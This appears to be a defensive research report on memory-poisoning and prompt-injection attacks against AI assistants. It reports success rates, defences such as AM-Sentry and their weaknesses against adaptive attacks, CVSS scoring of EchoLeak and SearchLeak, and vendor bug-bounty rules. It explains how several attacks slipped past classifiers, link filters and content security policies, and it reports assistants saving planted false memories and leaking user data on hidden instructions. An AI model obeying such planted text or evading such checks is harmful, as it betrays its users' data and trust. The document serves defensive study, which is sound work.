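*Hidden in Memory* includes a manual check, which is the closest these experiments came to a live product. The false memory got into ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 attempts each, and into Kimi in 22 of 25. The vendors' live defences evidently didn't stop these documents. But the researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so these figures don't show how often a new attack would succeed. The check also tested only whether the memory was stored, and somebody had to give the assistant the document.

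OpenClaw also objected to the MemGhost study, telling The Hacker News that its guidance recommends having a separate agent, without access to memory, read untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. The researchers hadn't tested that setup, and they had left out Claude Opus 4.6 because of its cost. Both complaints are reasonable, although Tenable got past a similar separation in ChatGPT by putting instructions in the summary.

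Earlier work assumed conditions more favorable to the attacker. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, in which the attacker plants false records in an agent's memory just by using the agent, which later misleads other users. The paper claims a high success rate under "realistic constraints". Torres and colleagues dispute that the constraints are realistic, because an attacker would need the victim's login to talk to the victim's personal agent. Their criticism is right for an assistant like ChatGPT, where saved memory belongs to one account. It is weaker for a company's agent that serves many people from a shared memory, because the attacker could be one of the users.

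The omissions so far mostly make the attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. Counting only one attempt makes them look less effective, since a real attacker can try again. If each email had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of three emails would succeed about 66% of the time. But repeated attempts are not always independent. In Leong's tests of open-weight models, which used settings meant to make their output repeatable, nearly every combination of model and defence leaked in all 40 runs or in none. Resending the same email to such a model would help the attacker little, though a differently worded one might work.

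### Defences and what they cost

Filters that look for suspicious text did poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming emails, missed about 92% of MemGhost's emails. Torres and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to look for prompt injections caught 85% of the GhostWriter messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact, such as a change of address, with no text that looked like an attack.

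Leong compared six defences over 5,040 runs, half of them without an attack, on nine open-weight models chosen mainly for being vulnerable. Two filters checked only the user's message, so the hostile document never reached them. Two others checked the document but never flagged it. Larger models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the document in all 50 trials and flagged no harmless ones. However, the hostile document was the same each time, and Leong didn't test these models as part of a working agent.

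Removing the agent's tool for recalling notes stopped the leaks in eight of the nine models. But in a separate test, three models that couldn't recall the rule found it again in the company's documents and leaked in 33% to 98% of runs. Removing the tool also takes away much of the reason for having a memory, and Leong didn't measure how much worse the agents became at tasks that need one.

Warnings in the assistant's own instructions are easier to add, but their effect varies a great deal. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs when given a simple warning against saving memories from outside content. An automatically refined warning reduced this to zero, and the models still saved notes when users directly asked them to. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the refined warning, GPT-5.4's rate rose only to 2.6%, but Kimi K2.6's rose from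 6.2% to 64.6%. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it may therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

That caution applies to AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against GhostWriter. Before the agent saves a note, a language model scores it on questions such as who sent it and whether it could redirect messages, and fixed rules then accept or reject it. With three of the four models, the strictest version reduced the share of malicious notes saved from about 98% to an average of 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored notes poorly and still saved 77%. Adding a second check when the agent recalls a note reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12% for the three stronger models and about 20% for Llama.

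In tests with the A-Mem memory system, AM-Sentry slightly reduced some models' accuracy. Their scores for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. AM-Sentry also needs one or two extra calls to a language model for each note. But the researchers measured usefulness on a simulated working week they had written themselves, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry.

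The simplest defence measured was to ask the assistant what it had done. When the user's request to OpenClaw also asked for an account of what it had checked and done, MemGhost's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% against GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. This only makes the reply longer, but it can't help when the agent works in the background. Even then, GPT-5.4 stored the false note in 67.9% of cases, so the user has to read the account, recognise the problem and delete the note.

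## What do standard severity scores capture, and what do they miss?

Vendors and journalists rarely publish a success rate for a new flaw and usually give its score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) instead. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, which counts as Critical. An analyst calculates the score by entering a few judgements about the flaw into a formula. For EchoLeak, an analyst could reasonably have made several of those judgements differently.

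### How CVSS 3.1 produces a number

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, owns CVSS. Microsoft scored EchoLeak with version 3.1, in which the analyst rates a flaw on eight "base metrics". Each rating has a fixed numerical value, except the Scope rating, which determines which version of the scoring formula applies. The ratings below come from the EchoLeak entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

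| Metric | What the analyst judges | Microsoft's rating | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None | 0.85 |
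| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Changed | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | Whether the service stops working | None | 0 |

Analysts abbreviate such a list to a "vector", a line of short codes in which AV:N, for example, means that the Attack Vector is Network. The calculation first combines the three kinds of damage:

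*ISS* = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

For EchoLeak this is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1, or 0.6568. When Scope is Changed, the next two steps are:

*Impact* = 7.52 × (*ISS* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*ISS* − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

*Exploitability* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI* ≈ 3.89

When Scope is Changed, the base score is 1.08 times the sum of *Impact* and *Exploitability*, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. For EchoLeak, that gives about 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. When Scope is Unchanged, *Impact* is 6.42 × *ISS*, and the formula omits the factor of 1.08. *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formula. It is published by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to the records that vendors submit.

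FIRST's CVSS group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the scoring formula until it roughly reproduced that sorting. Constants such as 7.52 and 0.029 come from this fitting and don't measure anything in the world. The group accepted errors of up to half a point. In its own example, a combination of ratings that it considers High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. EchoLeak scored 9.3, which is within that range even though Critical officially begins at 9.0.

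The formula is probably better than that tolerance suggests. NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, compared the scores with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The draft of NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* reports that the scores differed from the nearest set that fully agreed with those opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This comparison supports the formula, but it doesn't test whether an analyst chose the right ratings to put into it.

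### Changing one judgement at a time

User Interaction is the most doubtful of EchoLeak's ratings. Version 3.1 allows only None or Required. FIRST defines Required as a case in which a user must "take some action" before the attack can work, and it also counts processes that a user starts. The definition has no exception for ordinary actions, and someone had to ask Copilot a question before EchoLeak could do anything, so a literal reader would choose Required. Microsoft chose None, which fits the idea that an ordinary question isn't a click.

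Setting User Interaction to Required lowers its value from 0.85 to 0.62 and *Exploitability* to about 2.84. The score falls to 8.2, and the label changes from Critical to High.

Microsoft's choice of Changed for Scope is also open to argument. Scope is Changed when a flaw in one component affects resources controlled by a different "security authority", such as another application with its own access rules. (Scope doesn't measure how many users a flaw exposes, and Ravia's "LLM scope violation" is a separate idea.) Copilot could leak files from SharePoint, which has its own access rules, and Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as privilege escalation across trust boundaries. Both points favour Changed. The case for Unchanged is that Copilot was entitled to read everything it leaked, and all of it belonged to one user's Microsoft 365 account.

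High seems the better rating for Confidentiality, though Low could be defended too. FIRST's definition of High also covers a leak of limited information that causes direct and serious harm, as a leaked password or takeover plan would. Its definition of Low includes cases where the attacker has no control over which information leaks, and EchoLeak's attacker could get only what Copilot had gathered for the user's question.

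The formula gives these results for different readings of the same attack:

| Change to Microsoft's ratings | Base score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.3 | Critical |
| Integrity: None | 8.6 | High |
| User Interaction: Required | 8.2 | High |
| Scope: Unchanged | 8.2 | High |
| Attack Complexity: High | 7.5 | High |
| Confidentiality: Low | 7.2 | High |
| Scope: Unchanged, and Integrity: None | 7.5 | High |
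| Scope: Unchanged, Integrity: None, and User Interaction: Required | 6.5 | Medium |

Any one of the first five changes would remove the Critical label. The smallest lowers the score by 0.7 points, more than the largest error NIST found in the formula.

NVD published a different score of 7.5, or High, because its analysts rated Scope as Unchanged and Integrity as None. They added this score on 10 July 2025, a month after Microsoft's, according to the change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page on the tracking site cvefeed.io. NVD agreed with Microsoft about User Interaction, so the scores don't differ because of what counts as a click. News reports in June could only have used Microsoft's 9.3, which is still the score people usually quote.

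Neither Microsoft nor NVD gives reasons for its ratings in the record. Microsoft may have rated Integrity as Low because the attack altered Copilot's answer, for instance by leaving the hostile email out of its list of sources. NVD may have thought this too minor to count, or treated the attack only as a leak. Such disagreements are common enough that NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) compares the two organisations' ratings metric by metric.

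A score is hard to interpret without its vector, as two later Copilot flaws show. Both became public on 7 August 2025, and Microsoft gave them the same title, an information disclosure vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists one at 6.5 (*CVE-2025-53774*, 2025) and the other at 8.2 (*CVE-2025-53787*, 2025). Both scores also appear in the table above, and two different readings of EchoLeak produce 8.2. From the title and score alone, a reader can't tell whether the two flaws differ in what the victim did, what leaked or where the boundary lay. For this reason, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it.

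### What the base score leaves out

The base score includes a crude measure of what the victim must do and relies on an assumption about what the assistant can reach. It leaves out how long the effect lasts, how many people are exposed, and how often the attack succeeds.

Attack Complexity is the metric closest to a success rate, but it has only two values. FIRST uses Low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. That works well for ordinary software flaws, where the same input usually produces the same result, but the Grok leak worked in about 40% of attempts. An analyst could reasonably rate it High, because the attacker can't make Grok decrypt the text correctly, or Low, because an attacker who can try repeatedly will probably succeed soon. If its other ratings matched EchoLeak's, it would score 7.5 with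 High and 9.3 with Low. An attack that worked 5% of the time could get the same score as one that worked 60% of the time.

The formula also has no term for duration. FIRST mentions persistence only under Availability, where a service may remain down after an attack ends. Suppose one web page makes an assistant give a single false answer about a user's medication, and another puts the same falsehood into saved memory, where it affects answers for six months. In both cases the user asked for a summary of the page, nothing leaked and the assistant kept running. If the analyst rates User Interaction as Required, Scope as Unchanged and Integrity as High, both attacks score 6.5. With Integrity rated Low, both score 4.3. An analyst might choose High for the lasting attack because its consequences are more serious, but the rating would not show that duration was the reason.

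FIRST deliberately leaves the number of people exposed out of the score, and lists the number of customers and the money lost in a breach among the factors a company should consider separately. This makes sense for a system meant to describe the flaw itself, since the same bug would otherwise score differently as a product gained users. But it means that a score of 9.3 doesn't show whether an assistant has a few thousand users or hundreds of millions.

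FIRST tells analysts to assume whatever configuration an attack needs, including any connectors. If an attack on ChatGPT requires a connected Gmail account and web search, the analyst scores it as though every user had both. The base score therefore describes a reasonable worst case, and a user who has connected nothing may face no risk from a flaw rated Critical.

Customers can correct for this with CVSS's optional Environmental metrics, which let an organisation rate how important confidentiality is to it or replace a base rating that doesn't fit its set-up. With Microsoft's ratings for EchoLeak, a company would get a score of 7.6 if it rated confidentiality as low in importance and 10.0 if it rated it as high. Few individual users of a chat assistant will calculate an adjusted score, and an employer may struggle to choose the ratings if it doesn't know which connectors its staff have turned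 on.

Microsoft also filled in the optional Temporal ratings, recording that no exploit code was available, that an official fix existed, and that it had confirmed the flaw. These ratings multiply the base score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, so Microsoft's complete vector gives EchoLeak a score of 8.1, in the High range. The tracking page on cvefeed.io lists six public exploits on GitHub, but the site compiles that list automatically. One entry is a tool for managing agents' identities, and two are collections linked to more than 800 vulnerabilities each.

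A separate system, EPSS, estimates daily the chance that someone will observe an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE lists an estimate of about 7% for EchoLeak more than a year after Microsoft fixed it, which is higher than the estimates for about 94% of vulnerabilities. People may still try the attack, but an attempt against a repaired service has little bearing on a customer's risk. EPSS also doesn't estimate whether an attempt would succeed.

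### What CVSS 4.0 adds

FIRST released version 4.0 of its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) on 1 November 2023, more than a year and a half before Microsoft used version 3.1 to score EchoLeak. Version 4.0 makes several changes that matter for assistants.

The most helpful change in CVSS 4.0 divides User Interaction into None, Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's content, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active requires a specific, conscious act, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a warning. Passive is an imperfect fit for EchoLeak, because a user who asks Copilot about their week has no direct contact with the hostile email, but it is closer than either choice in CVSS 3.1. Uploading the attacker's file, as in ZombieAgent's memory attack, would usually be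 Active. An analyst could therefore record a difference between the two attacks that is lost when both are called "zero-click".

Version 4.0 also drops Scope. Instead, the analyst rates the damage to the vulnerable system and, separately, to any "subsequent systems" beyond it. FIRST counts a database that serves only one smart speaker as part of the speaker. By the same logic, ChatGPT's saved memory is part of ChatGPT, while Gmail is a subsequent system because people also use it without ChatGPT. If a calendar invitation makes Gemini switch on a boiler, the boiler is also a subsequent system. Analysts may still disagree about where one system ends, particularly when one company makes the assistant, the mailbox and the file store, but the vector will show where they think the damage occurred.

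In CVSS 4.0, FIRST redefined Attack Complexity so that it is High when the attacker has to get around security measures in the product. Aim's EchoLeak attack got past a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy, so an analyst might choose High. Awkwardly, an attack on an assistant with several flawed safeguards would then get a lower severity score than the same attack on an assistant with none. High describes the difficulty of first finding the attack better than the difficulty of copying the email later. An analyst could instead choose Low because the email needed no changes for each new victim.

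A new metric called Attack Requirements now covers the role of chance. An analyst marks it Present if the attack depends on conditions in the running system that the attacker doesn't fully control, and may need several attempts. That describes prompt injection fairly well, but the metric again has only two values, so an attack that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 4% of the time would both be marked Present.

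Two other additions, Automatable and Recovery, seem to address the questions about reach and duration. Automatable records whether an attacker could automate an attack across many targets. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, makes a similar judgement in a different system, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), and rated EchoLeak automatable. That rating is sensible for an attack by email, but it doesn't measure how many recipients use Copilot.

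The Recovery metric records whether a system returns to normal by itself, needs a person to intervene, or can't recover. It fits poisoned memories poorly because FIRST designed it around restoring a service's performance and availability, and an assistant with a poisoned memory usually keeps working normally. A poisoned memory would seem to rate as needing a person, since somebody has to delete the note, but that rating doesn't capture the main difficulty, which is that the user may not know there is anything to recover from.

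Neither metric changes the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* places both in a "supplemental" group that only adds context, and customers can decide how much weight to give them. A leak that ends after one reply may therefore get the same score as one that continues for months, with the difference shown only in a field that the vendor can leave blank.

The rules for physical harm are similar. A vendor's Safety rating is supplemental and doesn't affect the score, but a customer can enter its own, which does. The customer's rating applies when major injury to at least one person is foreseeable. A hospital could use it for an attack like Radware's, in which a false medical history led ChatGPT to give harmful advice, but the vendor's published base score would stay the same.

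### OWASP's score for AI agents

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS to AI agents. It is a project of OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for the flaw. The analyst then uses a rubric to rate ten "risk amplification factors", which feed into a separate Agentic AI Risk Score. The factors address a weakness in CVSS, which has no metric for how independently a system acts. OWASP calls an agent a "force multiplier", meaning a flaw that would do modest harm in a simple program can do more in one that acts by itself. OWASP's list of core risks also has separate entries for manipulating an agent's memory and for manipulating its goals or instructions, so it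 treats memory poisoning as more than altered data.

OWASP itself warns of a statistical problem with this approach. Ratings like low, medium and high are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. Converting them to numbers and doing arithmetic treats those gaps as known. For example, the result may count a step up in an agent's independence exactly as much as a step up in its use of memory, though nobody has measured whether the two are equal. CVSS has the same problem, but FIRST could tune its numbers against a large stock of known vulnerabilities. There are far fewer well-documented flaws in AI agents to tune AIVSS against.

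Any disagreement about the underlying CVSS score also carries over into AIVSS. If two analysts differ over whether a routine question counts as interaction, rating the agent on ten more factors won't settle it, and they may disagree about those factors too. Analysts may also count the same danger twice. For example, an analyst who has already rated the damage to a connected mailbox as High might raise the score again because the agent can use the mailbox.

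Outside researchers would also have trouble with the ratings, because vendors reveal little about how their assistants choose tools or store memories. The GCVE entry for EchoLeak has CVSS, SSVC and EPSS ratings but no AIVSS rating.

### Can the scores tell attacks apart?

A severity score is useful for setting priorities only if it gives different numbers to attacks that differ in seriousness. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether traditional scoring systems do this in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They used 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The types included prompt injection, two kinds of jailbreak (getting a model to break its own safety rules), and attacks that steal a model or corrupt its training data.

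Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. For DREAD and OWASP, which use numerical factors, they measured how widely each factor's scores varied relative to their average. CVSS and SSVC use categories, so they calculated entropy instead, which is zero if every attack gets the same rating and rises as the ratings spread out. The scores varied little from one attack to another. Systems with more general factors separated the attacks somewhat better, and the researchers concluded that language models need more flexible metrics of their own.

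The raters, however, were language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI. The researchers used models because having experts score 56 attacks in four scoring systems could have taken months or years. They averaged the three models' ratings for each factor, rounded the result to the nearest unit, and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. But averaging and rounding tend to remove differences, and language models may give similar ratings to anything described as an attack on a language model. It is therefore hard to tell from the study whether the scoring systems or the raters failed to distinguish between attacks.

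The researchers checked the models against nine older vulnerabilities that already had official ratings. In their published comparison, the models' CVSS ratings matched the official ones exactly for seven of the nine, but their SSVC ratings matched for only one. The vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official scores in training. Even the CVSS result therefore doesn't show that the models can score a new kind of attack.

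Low variation in scores wouldn't prove a scoring system wrong, because the 56 attacks may have been about equally serious, and the study had no independent measure of their severity. Only eight of the attacks were prompt injections. A jailbreak may not lead to stolen data or damaged files, so CVSS has little to measure. EchoLeak leaked private documents, the kind of harm CVSS was built to describe.

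Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept the earlier study's finding but argue that it scored the wrong thing. They argue that CVSS fails to separate attacks on language models when analysts score each attack in isolation, and does better when they score the whole route to an attacker's goal. They modelled a healthcare assistant and drew a tree of routes to each of three goals, including leaking patient records. In a simple example, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages, and then carry out a prompt injection.

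One study gave each step of an attack a CVSS 3.1 exploitability rating and combined the ratings along each route an attacker could take. It represented a defence as a change to the rating of the step it protects. Many routes passed through the same few points, which suggests where a defence would help most. For assistants, this approach is better than a single score, since EchoLeak succeeded only because several safeguards failed in sequence.

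CVSS's exploitability numbers are weights that FIRST chose to reproduce a ranking, so the 0.85 for "no interaction" is not a probability. Combining the weights can show that one route is easier than another, but not how often either would work. Researchers have to run the attack to measure that, as they did in the memory-poisoning experiments.

### Why defenders still use a rough score

Security teams often have far more reported flaws than they can study, and a common score helps them decide where to start. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS partly because security teams already use it and it connects to a large body of data on real vulnerabilities. They consider DREAD and informal ratings easier to apply, but think the results are harder to compare with anything else. A new score designed for AI might describe prompt injection better but be less useful if a team couldn't use it to compare a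 flaw in Copilot with one in its email server.

The score is also steadier than the dispute over EchoLeak's label might suggest. Microsoft and NVD disagree by 1.8 points, but either score is reason enough for a team to take the flaw seriously, and lowering it to Medium takes several changes at once. The disagreement matters more to an organisation with a special rule for flaws rated 9.0 or above, or to someone ranking one assistant's flaws against another's.

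The bigger limitation for customers is that CVSS scores mostly help prioritize patching. The EchoLeak record marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning Microsoft runs the software. Customers had no patch to apply, yet the cvefeed.io page advises readers to update Copilot to the latest version and apply patches promptly. A high score could still help customers decide whether to stop the assistant from reading email from outside the company, which would also reduce the risk from the next such flaw.

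## How do Microsoft, Google and OpenAI rate such reports?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI rate reported attacks by rules that differ from CVSS and from one another. Microsoft assigns a severity level according to what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. Google sets a maximum reward for each kind of harm. OpenAI mainly sets conditions that a report must meet. Only Google has a category for persistent attacks, and it offers much less for them than for data theft.

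### Microsoft's line between Critical and Important

Microsoft publishes a severity table for flaws in AI systems, with levels from Low to Critical. In the June 2026 version, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions for that user, with "no user interaction (e.g., zero click)". If the same attack needs some interaction, such as "one or more clicks", it is Important, the next level down.

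The table doesn't define interaction, so the severity label can depend on what counts as a click. EchoLeak is Critical if the user's question to Copilot doesn't count, as in Microsoft's CVSS rating, and Important if it does. The Important level is also broad, since "one or more clicks" could mean opening one link or uploading a file and then approving a warning.

*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced Microsoft's classification in 2023, excludes cases in which only the attacker sees the manipulated answer, because nobody else is harmed. Getting text into a prompt counts as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. That rule is sensible for a product like Copilot, which can't read email without letting strangers put text into its context.

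The table has no entry for persistence. Microsoft places prompt injection in a category for attacks that manipulate the response to "individual inference requests" without modifying the model. A poisoned memory doesn't modify the model either, but it can affect hundreds of later requests. The 2023 version also had a category for tampering during training, in which Microsoft considered whether a hidden flaw persisted into the finished model. That category wouldn't have covered saved memory, which is separate from the model.

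A planted memory that leaks data still fits Microsoft's table, because the table covers data leaks. A planted false note about the user's medication is harder to place. The nearest entry is the row for attacks that let someone "influence or manipulate the generated output". Microsoft also lists content problems as in or out of scope without rating their severity, but its entry on false information concerns attempts to mislead the public. The company says its lists are incomplete and it may classify other problems at its discretion, so it wouldn't necessarily reject a report about the note.

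### SearchLeak, a one-click attack rated Critical

SearchLeak is a good test of Microsoft's rule because even its discoverers called it a one-click attack. *SearchLeak*, which the data security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, describes a link to the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious sites would probably let it through. When the victim clicks it, Copilot treats text inside the link as a request from the victim, much as ChatGPT did with the links Tenable reported. Copilot then searches the victim's mailbox and puts what it finds into the address of an image.

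Two safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving. Microsoft's software converts any formatting code in a finished answer into harmless text, but the browser displays the answer while Copilot is still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy should then have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, which would fetch an outside image, as a Teams feature had done in EchoLeak.

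Varonis says an attacker could have reached anything Copilot could search on the user's behalf, including calendars and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. In its walkthrough, the attack steals the title of one email, which is enough to expose a login code if the title contains one. The theft was fast, but the victim could see Copilot working and might have noticed an odd answer. The attack left nothing in Copilot afterwards.

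Varonis had already used this kind of link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack it called Reprompt. Microsoft received that report in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The technique still worked on the enterprise product.

The severity table rates data theft that needs one click as Important. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42824 published on 4 June, rates SearchLeak Critical, even though it records that user interaction is required. The same advisory gives SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, which is Medium.

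The advisory doesn't explain why its severity label differs from Microsoft's published table. Microsoft describes the table as guidance and says it also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, so it may have taken into account that getting a user to click once on a trusted address is easy. It may also have applied its general severity scale, because the advisory classifies SearchLeak as command injection, an older category of software flaw.

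As with SearchLeak, Microsoft (2026) labelled CVE-2026-42895 Critical and gave it a score of 6.5, although the attack required user interaction. This Copilot flaw let an attacker tamper with data. A Critical label on a Copilot flaw therefore doesn't show that the attack was zero-click. Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* lists a third Copilot flaw as Important with a score of 7.1, so a security team would rank it last of the three by label but first by score.

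Sources disagree about the severity score of a one-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. The Next Web said the 7.5 was a mistake and that both records showed 6.5. The cvefeed.io page on the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), supports The Hacker News. It shows that an analysis on 8 June added a score of 7.5, with User Interaction changed to None and every other rating the same.

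That rating is hard to defend, because clicking an attacker's link is interaction under any interpretation. The click was probably missed because the analysis came a week before Varonis published, when the public description was a single sentence that didn't mention it. Microsoft did record a click in its own ratings, however.

### What Google pays for persistence

Google has run a separate reward programme for AI flaws since October 2025, when two of its security executives announced it in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Google had already paid more than $430,000 for some AI reports under older rules, but its engineers admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

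Google's maximum reward depends on the harm and the product. Google pays the most for reports about its "flagship" products, which are Gemini, Google Search and the main Workspace applications. For these, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists maximums of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, which Google calls "rogue actions", and $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. Particle's *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* reports a maximum of $5,000 for "context manipulation", the category for persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. Bonuses for novelty and for a well-written report can raise a single payment to $30,000.

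These amounts suggest that Google considers persistence a fairly minor harm unless it leads to something else. That makes sense for a planted note that only changes the style of Gemini's answers, but less so for a false medical note that could influence advice for months without stealing data or changing anything outside the assistant.

Persistence probably adds little to the reward for a more serious attack either. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that one panel will issue "the highest reward possible" across its categories, which suggests that Google pays only for the worst effect. If so, the $15,000 limit, before any bonus, would be the same whether a leak lasts for one reply or for months.

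A researcher who poisoned Gemini's memory could still argue for the larger amount. Google's top category covers any change to a victim's account or data that has "a clear security impact", according to TechRadar. A saved memory is data in the victim's account, as Rehberger argued about ChatGPT. The researcher would then have to show that the change had a clear security impact. An instruction to forward the user's documents would probably qualify, but a false preference for a brand of drink probably wouldn't.

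Google's distinction between security and abuse may explain the lower reward. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk is often part of a feature that Google wants to keep, so the company adds protections against misuse instead. The AI programme's categories are coded S1, S2 and A1 to A6, apparently for security and abuse. If rogue actions and data theft are the two security categories, as their higher rewards suggest, context manipulation counts as abuse. A memory feature has to accept new notes, so Google can't simply close the loophole. But users expect that strangers can't write those notes, so it is reasonable to call it a security failure when one does.

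SecurityWeek says Google's reward programme doesn't cover prompt injection, while TechRadar lists it among the flaws covered. Google probably doesn't pay for showing only that Gemini followed a stranger's instruction, but probably does if that instruction caused one of the listed harms. Google says a reward programme isn't "the right format" for jailbreaks and other content problems. It wants users to report these through the feedback tools in each product, where they can include details such as the model and the context.

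Reward limits are also an imperfect guide to severity because they reflect what Google wants researchers to look for and perhaps how hard each kind of flaw is to find. If planting a memory is much easier than stealing data, Google might offer less for it even if it considers the two equally harmful.

### OpenAI's 50% requirement

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The new programme accepts reports of real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". OpenAI closed Rehberger's memory report in 2024 as a "model safety issue", and reports of that kind can now go to the new programme. OpenAI may move reports between the two programmes.

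One OpenAI category covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's browser. To qualify, an attack must make the agent take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information, and it must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI doesn't mention persistence, and it doesn't say how many clicks the victim may make or whether saving a false memory is a harmful action.

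OpenAI doesn't explain the 50% figure, but it has good reasons to ask for reliability. A single screenshot may show a fluke. Engineers also need to reproduce an attack before they can fix it, and if the attack usually fails, they will struggle to tell whether their fix worked.

OpenAI's 50% requirement measures how reliable an attack is, but an attacker who can send the same email to everyone doesn't need reliability. If an attack reaches *N* people who meet its conditions and works on each with probability *p*, the expected number of victims is *N* × *p*. An attack that reached a million such people and worked 5% of the time would have about 50,000 victims but fall far short of the requirement, while one that reached a hundred people and worked 90% of the time would pass with about 90 victims. The Grok leak, with a success rate of about 40%, would also have failed.

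Whether an attack passes also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each email independently works 10% of the time, seven emails to the same person have about a 52% chance of working at least once. The seven would pass the test if OpenAI counted them as one attempt, though a single email would fail.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of runs, and a short test can easily misjudge whether an attack meets the 50% threshold. In ten independent runs, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding five or more times, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A hundred runs would make both errors much less likely.

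The 50% figure is only an eligibility requirement, so OpenAI may still consider an attack harmful if it falls short. The company may also reward other flaws case by case if they could directly harm users and have a specific fix. Still, a researcher whose attack works 20% of the time has less reason to spend weeks on a report, even though OpenAI would want to know about an attack that worked on one ChatGPT user in five.

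### Anthropic's separate programmes

Anthropic divides its rules among several programmes. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers "technical vulnerabilities". The examples it gives are all conventional flaws, such as the request forgery behind Tainted Memories, but they are introduced by "such as" and so don't rule out prompt injection. On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) moved its vulnerability reports into a public bug bounty. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably whatever the request, so it concerns users who misuse Claude more than third parties who use Claude to attack its user.

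If a user lets Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose to grant that permission. That is fair to a programmer who understands the setting, but it would be harder to justify for an ordinary user who connected a mailbox because the assistant suggested it.

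### The same attack under three sets of rules

The next table applies the three main vendors' published rules to four kinds of attack. Google's amounts are the maximum rewards for flagship products, before bonuses.

| Attack | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email leaks data after an ordinary question | Critical if the question doesn't count as interaction, otherwise Important | Data theft, up to $15,000 | Accepted if it takes over an agent at least 50% of the time |
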